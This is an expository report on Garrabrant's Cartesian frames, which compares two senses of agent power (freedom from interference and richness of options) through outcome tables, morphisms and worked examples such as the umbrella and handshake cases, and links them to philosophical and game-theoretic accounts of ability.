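# Two Senses of Agent Power: Freedom from Interference and Richness of Options

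## Agent and environment as a table of outcomes

An agent's power is its ability to make a difference to what happens. People call an agent more powerful when others can do less to obstruct it, or when there are more things it can do. The two usually go together, but not always. A traveller with a single road that nobody can close is very hard to obstruct, but she has almost no options. If she instead has five roads, each with a gate that a neighbour can lock, she has plenty of options, but the neighbour can still stop her from travelling.

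Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an American non-profit that works on the theory of artificial intelligence), distinguished these two senses in 2020. He had defined a relation between agents, "at least as strong as", using pairs of maps called morphisms, and he noticed from a small example about a handshake that the relation did not distinguish the two senses. Both the relation and the example belong to a general model of an agent in an environment, which requires only sets and functions.

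### Options, moves and outcomes

Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, builds the model from three sets and one function. W is the set of possible outcomes. A is the set of the agent's options, and E is the set of the environment's moves. The function, for which he writes a dot, gives one outcome for every pair: a·e is what happens if the agent takes option a and the environment's move is e. Put together, this is a triple

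C = (A, E, ·), where · : A × E → W.

Garrabrant calls the triple a Cartesian frame. This report calls it a table because, when A and E are finite, it can be written as one, with a row for each option, a column for each of the environment's moves, and an outcome in each cell. The same outcome may appear in several cells, and W may contain outcomes that appear in none.

"Cartesian" alludes to Descartes, because within any one table the agent is cleanly separate from its surroundings, like a Cartesian soul. "Frame" is there because the separation is only one way of carving up the same set of outcomes. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, a version of the theory for philosophers, take a corporation as their example. One can treat the whole firm as the agent, or only its sales department, in which case the finance department moves over into the columns. (Mathematicians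 had studied the same objects for other purposes as Chu spaces.)

An option is a complete way the agent can choose to be, not a single action. For a chess player, it would be a full plan with a reply to anything her opponent might do, and the outcome would be a whole game. The table can therefore represent something that takes time, even though it has no time steps.

### Two readings of a column

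The columns can represent another party's choices. The table is then very close to the normal form of a game, where each player picks a strategy and the cell gives the result, except that each cell holds an outcome instead of a pair of payoffs. The columns can also represent possible states of the world, which makes the table a decision matrix, as used in decision theory. The rows are the agent's possible acts, and the range of columns represents what she does not know when she chooses.

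The formalism does not distinguish these readings. A neighbour who may lock the gate and a landslide that may block the road each add a column with the same outcomes to the traveller's table. This seems right for describing what she can get done, since she is equally stuck. But it loses information about whether somebody has power over her, because a landslide, unlike a neighbour, has no will. The phrase "the environment's move" covers both cases, so it does not imply that anyone made a choice.

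The agent and the environment also have symmetric roles in the table. Swapping the rows and columns gives another valid table, which describes the same situation from the environment's side.

### What the table leaves out

The table lists what the agent could do, not what she wants or what she will actually do. Garrabrant says explicitly that utility functions can be added to the table later, and that the theory itself is about an agent's options. So "stronger" cannot mean "better off" here, because gaining an option she would never take still makes an agent's table longer.

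The table also has no probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues list a probability measure over the columns among the things still to add. Without one, a column that almost never occurs counts as much as one that occurs often.

The model assumes that the agent chooses freely. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this assumption fits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". The table can be used to work out what follows if agents have this power, but it doesn't show that they do.

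### Ensuring, preventing and controlling

Garrabrant describes an agent's power by means of sets of outcomes. A set of outcomes amounts to a property of the world: the property "the road is open" is just the set of all outcomes in which the road is open. A set S is *ensurable* when some option leads into it whatever the environment does:

Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W : there is an a in A such that, for every e in E, a·e ∈ S}.

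In the table, this means that at least one row lies entirely inside S. The same option has to work against every column. Swapping "there is" and "for every" would give a weaker condition, in which each column could have a different option that works.

A set is *preventable* when some option keeps the world out of it whatever the environment does, and *controllable* when the agent can do either:

Prevent(C) = {S ⊆ W : there is an a in A such that, for every e in E, a·e ∉ S},

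Ctrl(C) = Ensure(C) ∩ Prevent(C).

Preventing S means ensuring its complement, everything in W outside S. So an agent who controls whether S happens also controls whether its complement does. An agent who can ensure a set can also ensure any set that contains it, because a row inside the smaller set is also inside the larger one. Control does not always carry over to larger sets, because an agent who can prevent the smaller set may be unable to prevent the larger one.

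In Garrabrant's running example, the agent either carries an umbrella or doesn't, and the weather is either rainy or sunny. This gives four outcomes, which have two-letter labels here (ur for "umbrella and rain", ns for "no umbrella and sun", and so on).

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |

The four outcomes form sixteen sets, counting the empty set and W. The slides for Garrabrant's talk *Cartesian Frames* (2020) list the seven that are ensurable: the two rows {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, the four sets with three members, and W. Only the two rows are controllable, which means the agent controls only whether she carries an umbrella.

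The property of staying dry is the set {ur, us, ns}. She can ensure it by carrying the umbrella. She cannot prevent it, because that would take a row with nr in every cell, and she stays dry whenever the sun shines. Because she cannot do both, staying dry is not under her control. She can neither ensure nor prevent rain, which is the set {ur, nr}.

Now let her look out of the window before she decides. Two more options appear, because she can make the umbrella depend on the weather:

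| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |
| umbrella only if it rains | ur | ns |
| umbrella only if the sun shines | nr | us |

The two new rows, {ur, ns} and {nr, us}, bring the number of ensurable sets from seven to nine. Only the four rows are controllable. She can now control whether her umbrella matches the weather, but she still cannot control the weather.

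Looking out of the window lengthens the table because, in this model, observing something means being able to act differently according to it. Garrabrant calls a set S observable when, for any two options, there is a further option that agrees with one of them whenever the outcome is in S and with the other whenever it is not. The rain is observable in the four-row table but not in the two-row table. He also proves that no set is both observable and controllable, as long as E is not empty. If the agent can observe S, every column must lie wholly inside S or wholly outside it. If she can control S, some row lies inside S and another lies outside, so every column contains outcomes of both kinds, which contradicts the condition for observing S.

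### When two options are the same option

No row in the table is more basic than another, since the four rows differ only in the outcomes in their cells. Always carrying an umbrella and never carrying one may look like the basic choices, with the other two rows combining them according to the weather. Garrabrant points out that this description can be reversed. If "match the weather" and "mismatch the weather" are the simple choices, then always carrying an umbrella becomes the complicated plan of matching if it rains and mismatching if it does not.

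This suggests a test for when two options are really one. Suppose somebody splits the row "umbrella" into "umbrella in the left hand" and "umbrella in the right hand". If the outcomes are still the same four, the two new rows agree in every cell. Garrabrant and colleagues treat such rows as duplicates, and they do the same for columns:

a₀ ~ a₁ when a₀·e = a₁·e for every e in E,

e₀ ~ e₁ when a·e₀ = a·e₁ for every a in A.

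The *biextensional collapse* of a table is the table left after removing all but one row from each group of duplicate rows and all but one column from each group of duplicate columns. Two tables are *biextensionally equivalent* when their collapses are the same apart from the labels on the rows and columns. Options that differ in at least one cell are *distinct options*.

Merging duplicates keeps an agent from counting as more powerful just because someone described her in more detail. Otherwise, a count of rows would rise with each hand, each finger and each way of holding the handle, even though she could achieve nothing new. Ensurable sets avoid this problem even without merging, because they depend only on which outcomes occur together in a row, and copying a row or column doesn't change that. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) gives a proof in terms of morphisms,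 and the controllable sets stay the same too.

Whether two rows or columns are duplicates depends on how finely W describes the world. If W had separate outcomes for the left and right hands, the two umbrella rows would be distinct, as they should be if the hand matters for something. Garrabrant and colleagues show the effect on columns with an agent who can choose whether to ask for chocolate. In two of the four columns, there is only an orange or an apple. In the other two, there is the same fruit plus chocolate, which she gets if she asks.

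| | orange only | apple only | orange, chocolate | apple, chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| do not ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

All four columns are different. If we describe the outcomes only by how much she enjoys the snack, 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, the two columns without chocolate become equal, and so do the two with it, which leaves a table of two rows and two columns. Any count of options or of the environment's moves therefore depends on the choice of W, which has to be justified on other grounds. Two rows that agree in a thousand cells and differ in one still count as distinct, however little anyone cares about that cell.

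### Promises and commitments

Garrabrant's third version of the umbrella story adds a column to the four-row table. In this column a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so the outcome is m in every row. The nine ensurable sets remain ensurable only with m added to each. For example, the agent can still ensure that she carries an umbrella *or* the meteor strikes. She no longer has any controllable sets, because any set she can ensure must contain m and any set she can prevent must exclude it. This result is harsh, since she has four distinct options and can use all of them whenever no meteor strikes. It comes from requiring a guarantee against every column, and one remedy is to describe what she can do assuming there is no meteor.

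That remedy is an instance of a *promise*, which deletes columns. Given a table C = (A, E, ·) and a subset F of E, the promise that the environment's move will come from F turns the table into (A, F, ·) and leaves the remaining cells unchanged. Garrabrant calls this operation "assume". A *commitment* deletes rows. Given a subset B of A, it turns the table into (B, E, ·), which *Committing, Assuming, Externalizing, and Internalizing* (Garrabrant, 2020) describes as the perspective of an agent who has committed herself to choose from B.

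When a column is another party's choice, the word "promise" is almost literal, as when the neighbour undertakes not to lock the gate. When a column is a state of the world, the agent learns or assumes that some states are ruled out. Deleting a column means ruling it out completely, so a promise the neighbour might break or a forecast that might be wrong leaves the column in place. Similarly, a resolution the agent could go back on does not remove a row. A promise of rain removes the column for sun, whereas looking out of the window keeps both columns and adds rows.

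How do such changes bear on what an agent can ensure? Two short proofs settle the basic facts.

Adding rows to the table keeps every ensurable set ensurable. Suppose S is ensurable in (A, E, ·), so some a in A has a·e ∈ S for every e in E. If A′ contains A and the outcomes in the old rows don't change, then a is also in A′, so S is ensurable in (A′, E, ·).

*Deleted columns.* Suppose again that a·e ∈ S for every e in E. If F is a subset of E, then a·e ∈ S for every e in F, so S is ensurable in (A, F, ·).

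Replacing S with its complement in the same argument shows that preventable sets also survive both changes, and therefore that controllable sets do. The argument in reverse shows that a commitment can never make a new set ensurable. A sensible promise leaves at least one column, because if every column is deleted, each remaining option trivially satisfies "for every e" and every set becomes ensurable, even the empty one.

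An example from the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues illustrates both changes. A driver can take the seaside road or the highway. The seaside road makes her late in the rain and has a good view only in the sun, while the highway is always fast and has no view. Each cell in the paper's table contains a number for how much she likes the result, but it could equally contain the result itself.

| | rain | cloud | sun |
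|---|---|---|---|
| seaside road | late, no view | on time, no view | on time, sea view |
| highway | on time, no view | on time, no view | on time, no view |

Let S be the set of outcomes in which she arrives on time and has a view. Neither row lies inside S, so she cannot ensure it. Suppose she then discovers a country road that is as fast as the highway in any weather and has a nice view. This adds a row that lies wholly inside S, so S becomes ensurable. If she later commits herself to staying off that road, the row is removed and S is no longer ensurable. Suppose instead that she never learns of the country road but is guaranteed sun. The columns for rain and cloud disappear, the seaside row shrinks to the single outcome "on time, sea view", and S becomes ensurable even though she has no more options than she had at the start.

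## The view that strength is one relation between agents

Either a new road or a guarantee of sun was enough to let the driver ensure that she arrives on time and has a view. This suggests that a single comparison between agents might cover both kinds of gain. In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) proposed that an agent is at least as strong as another if she can copy whatever the other does, but an example in the same post made him doubt this.

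### Playing another agent's game

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be two tables over the same set of outcomes W. A *morphism* from C to D is a pair of functions

g : A → B and h : F → E, such that a·h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and every f in F.

The function g turns each option in C into an option in D, and the function h turns each move of D's environment into a move of C's environment. The equation requires the outcomes to agree.

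Garrabrant describes a morphism as an interface that lets C's agent play D's game. Suppose she enters an option a from her own table into a console, which carries out g(a) in D. D's environment makes some move f, which appears on her screen as h(f). The outcome in D is the same as the one her own table gives, a·h(f), so as far as she can tell, she is still playing her own game. The function h goes from D to C, the opposite direction to g, because the console has to show her the move that D's environment made.

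Each of the driver's two gains gives a morphism from her original table. When she finds the country road, g sends each old road to itself and h sends each kind of weather to itself. When she is guaranteed sun, g again sends each road to itself, and h sends the one remaining column, sun, to the original sun column. Garrabrant regards cases like these, where neither map merges any elements, as the clearest support for his reading. A is then in effect a part of B, and F a part of E, so D's agent has at least as many options and faces at most as many possible moves by the environment. If g or h does merge elements, one can duplicate rows or columns until it no longer does.

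The *Chu spaces* that mathematicians study often have only two outcomes, 0 and 1. In a topological space, for example, the points are the rows, the open sets are the columns, and a cell contains 1 if the point lies in the open set. A morphism between two such tables is a continuous function, which carries points forward and pulls open sets back. In 2004, before Garrabrant's posts, the economist Stefano Vannucci applied Chu spaces to game theory by treating game forms as Chu spaces. A game form is a game without its payoffs, and with two players it is a table of the kind used here. Garrabrant says that most of the mathematics in his post is standard. He adds the interpretation of the morphisms as statements about agents.

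The relation behaves as a comparison of strength should. Every table has a morphism to itself, and a morphism from C to D can be combined with one from D to a third table to give a morphism from C to the third. Any two agents, even two that the relation does not rank, have a weakest agent at least as strong as both. Garrabrant's example is Rebecca, who can treat a chessboard as a game or as a place to put her lunch. The agent who can choose which of these two Rebeccas to be is the weakest agent at least as strong as both.

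Any two agents also have a strongest agent below both of them. For example, suppose one agent is guaranteed rain and another is guaranteed sun, and each is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The strongest agent below both is the one in the four-row umbrella table, who looks out of the window before deciding. She has to be ready for either rain or sun, but she knows which it is when she acts.

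Many pairs of agents can't be ranked by strength. Garrabrant notes that two large tables picked at random will typically have no morphism between them in either direction. He doesn't treat this as a defect, and it need not be one, since there may be no fact about whether a good surgeon is stronger than a good sailor.

### Why copying is more than matching guarantees

A morphism from C to D implies that D's agent can ensure everything C's agent can:

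Ensure(C) ⊆ Ensure(D).

To see why, suppose some option a in C leads into S whatever C's environment does. D's agent can then take g(a). For any move f by D's environment, the outcome g(a) ⋆ f equals a·h(f), which lies in S because h(f) is a move of C's environment. The same argument works for preventing S, so controllable sets carry over too.

Another proof by Garrabrant treats ensuring as a case of the strength relation. A bystander who has one option and a promise that the outcome will lie in S has a table with a single row, with one cell for each member of S. A morphism from her table to C exists exactly when C has a row whose outcomes all lie in S. So an agent can ensure S exactly when she is at least as strong as this bystander, and the inclusion follows because morphisms compose.

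The converse fails. Here is the two-row umbrella table beside another in which the weather depends on what the agent does:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |

| | obliging weather | contrary weather |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | ns | nr |

Each row contains the same outcomes in both tables, so the ensurable sets are the same seven. But there is no morphism in either direction. A morphism from the ordinary table to the other would have to send "umbrella" to "umbrella" and "no umbrella" to "no umbrella", since no other row has the right outcomes. For h to match the obliging weather, the ordinary table would then have to contain a column with entries ur, ns, and it doesn't. A morphism in the reverse direction is impossible for the same reason.

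The difference matters once the agent can toss a coin. Suppose she wants her umbrella to match the weather, and she carries it if the coin lands heads. In the ordinary table, she has an even chance of a match whether or not it rains. In the other table, the coin doesn't help her if the weather goes against her. But if she wants rain, the coin guarantees her an even chance of it in the other table and no chance of it in the ordinary one. So each agent can do something the other cannot, although both can ensure exactly the same sets.

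A morphism rules this out because h(f) does not depend on which option the agent takes. If C's agent tosses a coin between two options, D's agent can toss the same coin between their images under g, and D's agent then has the same odds against any move f as C's agent has against h(f). Game theorists call this kind of copying strategy-stealing, and Garrabrant uses the term when he explains why a morphism is a stronger condition than the inclusion.

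The extra content also makes the relation harder to check. One can compare ensurable sets in finite tables by taking each row of C in turn and looking for a row of D whose outcomes all appear in that row of C. A morphism, however, requires a single h that works for all the rows together. With ten rows in each table, there are ten billion candidates for g, although each is quick to check. Garrabrant knew of no efficient general method for deciding whether a morphism exists, and he conjectured that the problem might be NP-complete. Proposed solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to verify, but nobody has a fast general method for solving them.

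Strength in this sense is also not the same as doing well. Suppose u assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent likes it. For finite tables, the worst that can happen to D's agent when she takes g(a) is

min over f of u(g(a) ⋆ f) = min over f of u(a·h(f)) ≥ min over e of u(a·e),

and the last term is the worst that can happen to C's agent when she takes a. So D's agent can guarantee herself at least as good a result, whatever her tastes. This settles the matter in a zero-sum game, where the environment is an opponent who gains whatever she loses. Garrabrant says that the stronger agent is strictly better off there, which is slightly too much, since the missing column may be one that the opponent would never have used. Outside zero-sum games even the weaker claim can fail, as he points out, because some of the columns that D lacks might have been good for her.

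### The student and her test

Garrabrant's first example is a student who can either stay up late to study for a test or ignore it. If she ignores it, she gets a C+. If she studies, she may oversleep and get a bad grade. If she does not oversleep, her grade depends on whether her teacher is typical or unusually demanding. Her table today is this:

| Today | oversleeps if she studies | typical teacher | demanding teacher |
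|---|---|---|---|
| study | bad grade | typical teacher's grade | demanding teacher's grade |
| ignore the test | C+ | C+ | C+ |

Yesterday she could also have planned to copy another student's answers, for a sure A+. She decided not to cheat, and Garrabrant treats this decision as binding. Before she made it, her table had another row:

| Yesterday | oversleeps if she studies | typical teacher | demanding teacher |
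|---|---|---|---|
| study | bad grade | typical teacher's grade | demanding teacher's grade |
| ignore the test | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| copy answers | A+ | A+ | A+ |

Now suppose that the teacher is in fact demanding and that the student learns this today. This has the effect of a promise from the environment, and it removes a column from today's table:

| Today, with the promise | oversleeps if she studies | demanding teacher |
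|---|---|---|
| study | bad grade | demanding teacher's grade |
| ignore the test | C+ | C+ |

One morphism from today's table to yesterday's sends each option and each column to itself and never uses the copying row. Another, from today's table to the one with the promise, keeps the options and sends the two remaining columns to the same columns in today's longer table. So the student was at least as strong yesterday as she is today, and she would be at least as strong today if she knew about the teacher.

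Neither morphism has a counterpart in the other direction, as long as the five grades are all different. She could ensure an A+ yesterday but not today. With the promise, she can study to ensure that she gets either the bad grade or the demanding teacher's grade. She cannot ensure this without the promise, because the teacher might be typical.

These two sets also show that yesterday's student and the student with the promise can't be ranked by strength. A morphism from yesterday's table to the promise table would make an A+ ensurable in the promise table, which has no A+ in it. A morphism the other way would require one of the three rows in yesterday's table to contain only the bad grade and the demanding teacher's grade, and none does. According to Garrabrant, the two students' options are too different for their strength to be compared directly.

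The promise in this example is bad news if demanding teachers give lower grades. The student who hears it can no longer hope for a typical teacher's grade, yet the relation ranks her above the student who has not heard it, which illustrates the non-zero-sum caveat. It is still reasonable to call her stronger in one respect, because she can choose between the test and her sleep with less uncertainty about the result of each choice.

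So far the single relation looks sound. The student ranks higher when she has an extra option or less to worry about, and the relation doesn't weigh one gain against the other.

### The handshake

The handshake example is smaller than the one about the student. Each of two parties either holds back or reaches out. If both reach out, they shake hands and the outcome is y. Otherwise, the outcome is x.

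| Handshake table | other holds back (e₀) | other reaches out (e₁) |
|---|---|---|
| hold back (a₀) | x | x |
| reach out (a₁) | x | y |

By comparison, in a table with one option b₀, one move f₀ and one outcome x, the agent has nothing to decide and nothing is uncertain.

There is a morphism from the handshake table to the single cell:

g(a₀) = g(a₁) = b₀, and h(f₀) = e₀.

The equation holds because both options give x against e₀, which is also what the cell contains. There is a morphism in the other direction as well:

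g(b₀) = a₀, and h(e₀) = h(e₁) = f₀.

This one works because a₀ gives x against both moves. So each agent is at least as strong as the other, and the relation ranks somebody who might shake hands as equal in strength to somebody who can do nothing.

Garrabrant explains the two morphisms by deriving the single cell from the handshake table in two ways. If the other party promises to hold back, the column e₁ disappears. The agent's two options then both give x, and merging these duplicates leaves the single cell. In this derivation, the agent of the cell is stronger, because the environment can do less to interfere with her. If instead the agent commits to holding back, the row a₁ disappears, the two columns become duplicates, and merging them leaves the same cell. In this derivation, the agent of the handshake table is stronger, because she can still produce x and can also try for y.

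He concluded that his informal explanation of morphisms "conflates two different notions of 'stronger.'" The agent of the cell is like the student who knows about her teacher, and the agent of the handshake table is like the student who has not yet ruled out cheating. The two notions never conflicted in the student's case because each gain had its own table.

Two tables can tie in this way without describing the same situation. The handshake table has no duplicate rows or columns, so it is not biextensionally equivalent to the single cell. Following the morphism to the cell and then the one back turns both of the agent's options into "hold back", so the possibility of a handshake is lost.

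Large tables can tie with the single cell too. The single cell has a morphism to any table in which some row contains only x, and any table in which some column contains only x has a morphism to the single cell. A table with a hundred options and a hundred moves therefore ties with the cell if one row and one column contain only x, even if each of the other 9,801 cells contains a different outcome. Many bargaining situations have this shape, with x as "no deal", because either side can walk away whatever the other does. Under the relation, a trader with thousands of possible bargains therefore ranks level with somebody who can make none.

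The relation can even rank an agent with more distinct options strictly below one with fewer. Garrabrant gave an example in reply to a reader who had tried to list every table with a morphism to a table of two rows and two columns. With the umbrella outcomes filled in, and with labels to make it easier to picture, it looks like this:

| | rain | sun | prank |
|---|---|---|---|
| black umbrella | ur | us | nr |
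| red umbrella | ur | us | ns |
| no umbrella | nr | ns | ur |

The two umbrellas differ only if there is a prank, in which somebody takes her umbrella or, if she has none, hands her one. Deleting the prank column makes their rows identical, and merging them leaves the ordinary umbrella table with two rows. So there is a morphism from this table to the ordinary one. There is no morphism in the other direction, because the ordinary agent can ensure the set {ur, us} by carrying her umbrella, while every row in this table contains an outcome outside that set. The agent with three distinct options is therefore strictly weaker. As Garrabrant told the reader, one can keep duplicating rows and adding columns to distinguish them, so there is no limit to how many distinct options the weaker agent may have.

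The relation ranks the ordinary agent higher because she is safe from pranks, whatever these extra options are worth. They are arguably not worth much, since they matter only when somebody plays a prank, but the ranking would be the same even if each umbrella led to something splendid in the third column.

### A promise, then the undoing of a commitment

Garrabrant later proved exactly what the relation combines, in the second of two decomposition theorems in *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* (Garrabrant, 2020). In the vocabulary of promises and commitments, a morphism from C to D exists exactly when some table M is both C after a promise and D after a commitment, ignoring duplicate rows and columns. One therefore gets from C to D by adding the promise, which gives M, and then undoing the commitment, which gives D.

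The proof builds M out of the morphism. Given g and h, let M have the options of C and the environment's moves of D, with outcomes

a ◇ f = a·h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f.

The two formulas agree because (g, h) is a morphism. The formula a·h(f) shows that every column of M is a column of C, though M may omit some columns and repeat others. Apart from duplicates, M is therefore C after a promise that deletes the columns h never uses. The formula g(a) ⋆ f shows that every row of M is a row of D, again with possible omissions and repeats. So, apart from duplicates, M is also D after a commitment to the options that g uses.

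For the other direction, suppose such an M exists. Deleting columns from C gives a morphism from C to M, as it did for the student who learned about her teacher. Restoring rows gives a morphism from M to D, as it did for the student who could still cheat. Adding or removing duplicates gives morphisms both ways. Composing these gives a morphism from C to D.

In both examples, one of the two steps is empty:

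| From | To | Promise | Commitment undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| student today | student yesterday | none | not to cheat |
| student today | student with the promise | the teacher is not typical | none |
| handshake table | single cell | the other will hold back | none |
| single cell | handshake table | none | to hold back |

The last two rows of this table form a loop. A promise reduces the handshake table to a single cell, and undoing a commitment turns that cell back into the handshake table. The column in which the other party reaches out returns, even though nobody released them from their promise to hold back. This happens because duplicate columns count as one. Once x is the only outcome left, a table with one column of x is equivalent to a table with two, and restoring the row "reach out" then fills one of these columns with x and the other with y. The single cell is the same whether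 a promise or a commitment produced it, so one can reach it through a promise and leave it by undoing a commitment.

This suggests replacing the single relation with two. D is *freer from interference* than C if D is C after a promise, and *richer in options* than C if C is D after a commitment, ignoring duplicates in both cases. When the tables are finite, neither relation produces ties like the handshake. If C is D after a commitment that removes at least one distinct option, then C has fewer distinct options than D, so no further commitment could lead from C back to D. The same argument, with columns in place of rows, covers promises. The single cell and the handshake table, which tie under the original relation, are therefore strictly ranked under both new ones, with the single cell freer from interference and the handshake table richer in options.

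The two senses are also mirror images. Garrabrant shows that swapping rows and columns in every table reverses every morphism, so if D's agent is at least as strong as C's, then C's environment is at least as strong as D's. When one party deletes a row from her table, the other party's table loses a column, so her commitment to hold back is a promise to the other party. One side's gain in options is the other's loss of freedom from interference, and vice versa, so a theory that treats both sides alike will naturally combine the two senses into one relation.

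The theorem still supports much of the view that strength is one relation, since it shows that every ranking comes only from gains of these two kinds. It also shows why one might keep the combined relation alongside the separate ones. Suppose that yesterday, when the student could still cheat, she also knew her teacher was demanding. She then had an extra option and less to worry about than the student today, and it would be odd to say that the two cannot be compared. Yet neither separate relation ranks them, because getting from today's table to yesterday's table with the promise requires both adding the promise and restoring rows. The combined relation ranks them because it allows both steps.

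The view is also still correct about what agents can guarantee. The agent of the handshake table and the agent of the single cell can each guarantee x and nothing more specific. If power means what an agent can bring about without anyone's help, the two are equally powerful, and the handshake adds nothing because it requires another agent's cooperation.

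## The view that power is what an agent can guarantee

An agent who gets a result only when others cooperate or she is lucky may seem to have no power over it. On this view, she has power over a result only if one of her options secures it whatever the environment does, so her powers are her ensurable sets. Philosophers came to this definition by asking what "can" means, and game theorists by asking what groups of players can force.

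### Drawing a red card

On a simple theory of "can", a person can do something if she does it in some possible situation that shares certain facts with the actual one, such as what she has learned and whether she owns a bicycle. The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in 1975 that this theory fails whichever facts one chooses.

In his example, someone has a pack of cards and cannot see the faces. If asked for a card that is red or black, she can draw one, but she cannot draw a red card on request, or a black one. The entry on abilities in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the problem this raises for the theory. According to the theory, if she can draw a red-or-black card, then she draws one in some relevant situation. That card is either red or black. If it is red, the theory implies that she can draw a red card, and if it is black, that she can draw a black one. So the theory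 implies that she has one of the two abilities, when in fact she has neither.

The principle that fails is

◇(A ∨ B) → (◇A ∨ ◇B),

where ◇ means "it is possible that" and ∨ means "or". It is a theorem of K, the weakest of the standard modal logics (the logics of possibility and necessity), so switching to a weaker standard logic does not help.

Kenny also denied that doing something shows that one can do it. Mandelkern (2024) quotes his examples in *The existential theory and Kenny's challenges*. A hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in her life. Kenny could never remember how to spell "seize", so he guessed, and he was right half the time. He thought that when we ask about ability, we are interested in exactly this difference between luck and skill. Mandelkern describes the debate over Kenny's claim as apparently deadlocked. The argument from the cards doesn't depend on how that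 debate is resolved, because nobody in that example has to succeed by luck.

Brown's *On the logic of ability* (1988) keeps possible situations but groups them into clusters, each containing the situations that might result from one action. A person can bring about A if, in at least one relevant cluster, A is true in every situation. In Brown's words, there is "an action open to me, the execution of which would assure" the result. On this account, "can" means that some action is possible and that, given that action, the result is necessary.

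Brown's clusters are the rows of a table, and his condition is the definition of an ensurable set. A pack of two cards is enough to show how it handles Kenny's example:

| | red card on the left | red card on the right |
|---|---|---|
| draw the left card | red | black |
| draw the right card | black | red |

Both rows lie inside {red, black}, but neither lies inside {red} or {black}. She can therefore ensure that she draws a red or black card, but she can't ensure either colour. Even if she happens to draw a red card, she couldn't have ensured that she would, so Brown's account also matches Kenny's on luck.

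The account works less well for "can't". Mandelkern (2024), in *Multi-modal and conditional views*, imagines a good darts player who often hits the bullseye but has no throw that guarantees it. If "can" requires a guarantee, it is true that she can't hit the bullseye, which sounds wrong. Relaxing the guarantee to allow occasional misses doesn't handle his second case, in which someone is about to draw a card and wins only if it is a club. She would be wrong to say "I can't win", yet she will lose three times out of four, which is too often to ignore. Mandelkern suggests that "can" implies reliable success and "can't" implies reliable failure, with a gap between them. Guaranteed power is therefore at best part of what people mean by "can". The guarantee account may still be right about power, as long as it doesn't imply that everyone who lacks a guarantee is helpless.

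### What each group can force

The economists Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced *effectivity functions* in 1982. An effectivity function E gives, for each group of players C, the family E(C) of all the sets of outcomes that C can force. When it comes from a game, the definition is

A coalition C can guarantee a set of outcomes X, written X ∈ E(C), when its members can jointly choose options that put the outcome in X whatever the other players do.

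If C is a single agent and the environment is the only other player, E(C) is the same as Ensure(C). E also covers other groups, including the group of all players and the empty group. The empty group has nothing to choose, so it can force only what will happen whatever the players do.

Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, illustrate this with two people who each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. The three outcomes are that they both hear Bach (b), both hear Stravinsky (s), or end up apart (p).

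| | other chooses Bach | other chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| choose Bach | b | p |
| choose Stravinsky | p | s |

| Group | Sets it can force |
|---|---|
| nobody | {b, p, s} |
| either person alone | {b, p}, {p, s}, {b, p, s} |
| both together | every non-empty set |

Each person can make sure that they don't both hear Stravinsky, or that they don't both hear Bach. Neither can alone make sure that they meet or that they miss each other. Together they can arrange any of the three outcomes.

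### Matching pennies

The order of "some" and "every" in the definition is important. Game theorists call the power defined so far *alpha-power*: one option works against every move by the others. *Beta-power* requires only that every move by the others has some answer:

S is in the agent's alpha-power when some a in A has a·e ∈ S for every e in E.

S is in the agent's beta-power when, for every e in E, some a in A has a·e ∈ S.

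Matching pennies is the standard game for showing the difference. Two players each put down a coin, and the outcome depends only on whether the coins match.

| | other shows heads | other shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| show heads | match | mismatch |
| show tails | mismatch | match |

This is the table for the two cards with different labels. No row contains only matches, so the agent has no alpha-power over a match. But she has beta-power over it, because she can match heads with heads and tails with tails. She has beta-power over a mismatch too.

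Beta-power is what the agent could ensure if she knew the column before choosing. Suppose she can follow any rule φ that picks an option φ(e) for each move e, as the agent with the umbrella could once she looked out of the window. She can then ensure S if some rule has φ(e)·e ∈ S for every e. Such a rule exists exactly when every move has an answer, because φ(e) is an answer to e, and she can build a rule by choosing one answer for each move. In matching pennies, the rule "show what the other shows" adds a row with a match in both cells. Someone who sees the faces of the cards can likewise draw a red one on request.

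The agent has beta-power over exactly those sets of outcomes that the other player cannot prevent. If S is not in the agent's beta-power, some column contains no outcome in S, so the other player can keep the world out of S by choosing that column. Conversely, if such a column exists, S is not in the agent's beta-power.

Alpha-power always implies beta-power, since an option that works against every move by the others also works against each one. But players can't always use their beta-powers at the same time, so these powers can't simply be added up. In matching pennies, one player has beta-power over a match and the other has beta-power over a mismatch. To use these powers together, each would have to choose after seeing the other's coin, which is impossible. Alpha-powers never conflict in this way, which is a good reason to prefer alpha-power as an account of what people can do when they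 act independently.

Matching pennies also shows how strict alpha-power is. The agent can toss her coin to get an even chance of a match whatever the other player does, but this adds nothing to her ensurable sets. Someone with only one option, which always gives a mismatch, can ensure {mismatch}, while the player of matching pennies can ensure only the set of both outcomes. Measured by guarantees, the player therefore has strictly less power than someone who has nothing to decide and can never match, because nobody can disturb that person's result. Garrabrant's strength relation does not rank these two agents, because there is no morphism between their tables in either direction.

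### Control, one-sided power and full inability

An agent who cannot ensure a result may still be able to prevent it. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, separates this case from the one in which she can do neither. For any set of outcomes S, there are four possibilities, and the two-row umbrella table has an example of each:

| Wang's term | Can ensure S | Can prevent S | Example of S |
|---|---|---|---|
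| full control | yes | yes | she carries an umbrella |
| positive determination | yes | no | she stays dry |
| adverse determination | no | yes | she gets wet |
| full inability | no | no | it rains |

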